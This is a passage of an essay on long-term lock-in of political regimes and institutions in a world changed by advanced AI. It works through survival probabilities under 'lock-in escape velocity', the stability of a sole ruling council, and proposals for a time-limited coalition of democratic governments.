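Lock-in escape velocity, MacAskill's term for using each period of security to arrange a longer one, could greatly extend a regime's life. Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of falling in its first decade. If every later decade were equally risky, it would have about a one in 38,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. But if each period it survived let it secure another twice as long, with the same 10% risk over the whole period, it would have a 17% chance of surviving 17 periods, which total 1.3 million years. If the risk also halved from each period to the next, it would have about an 81% chance of never falling.

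The risk has to keep shrinking in this way, which no regime in history has managed. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a regime could start before its leaders had decided what they wanted to preserve. Lock-in might not happen on any particular day. A government could set up surveillance to catch people making pathogens and still have it in place when it became useful against political opponents.

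If AI made technology and politics change many times faster, a person could live through several centuries' worth of wars and upheavals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people in power would then want far more stable institutions just to get safely through their own lifetimes, and after that it might take little extra effort to make those institutions last much longer.

Once only one capable actor is left, nobody else can end the deliberation. In the scenario above, that would remove nearly all the danger that had built up by 2037. But the council would have to keep wanting the deliberation to continue. If it had a 1% chance of changing its mind each year, the deliberation would have only about a 5% chance of lasting 300 years. For a 90% chance, the yearly chance of a change of mind would have to be below about one in 2,800. The council would also be under little pressure to think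 well. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on having to justify one's views to opponents, which a sole ruler never has to do.

The council might also give its power away. Forethought mentions that the first project could publish its model or hand the weights to political leaders, but that would be the project's own choice. To make a good outcome more likely, Forethought favours a coalition of democratic governments over a single one, under an interim agreement that expires after a fixed number of years. If one government became authoritarian, the others could resist it. The expiry date helps only if the members can still enforce it by then.

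A dominant institution could even exist to protect the deliberation. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe one that resists every source of change except those it has endorsed, such as democratic votes or the results of moral reflection. Lock-in escape velocity would then help the people deliberating, since the institution would become harder to overthrow with every decade. But in its early years, its own leaders could still change it easily, and they could remove the exception for votes before it became permanent.
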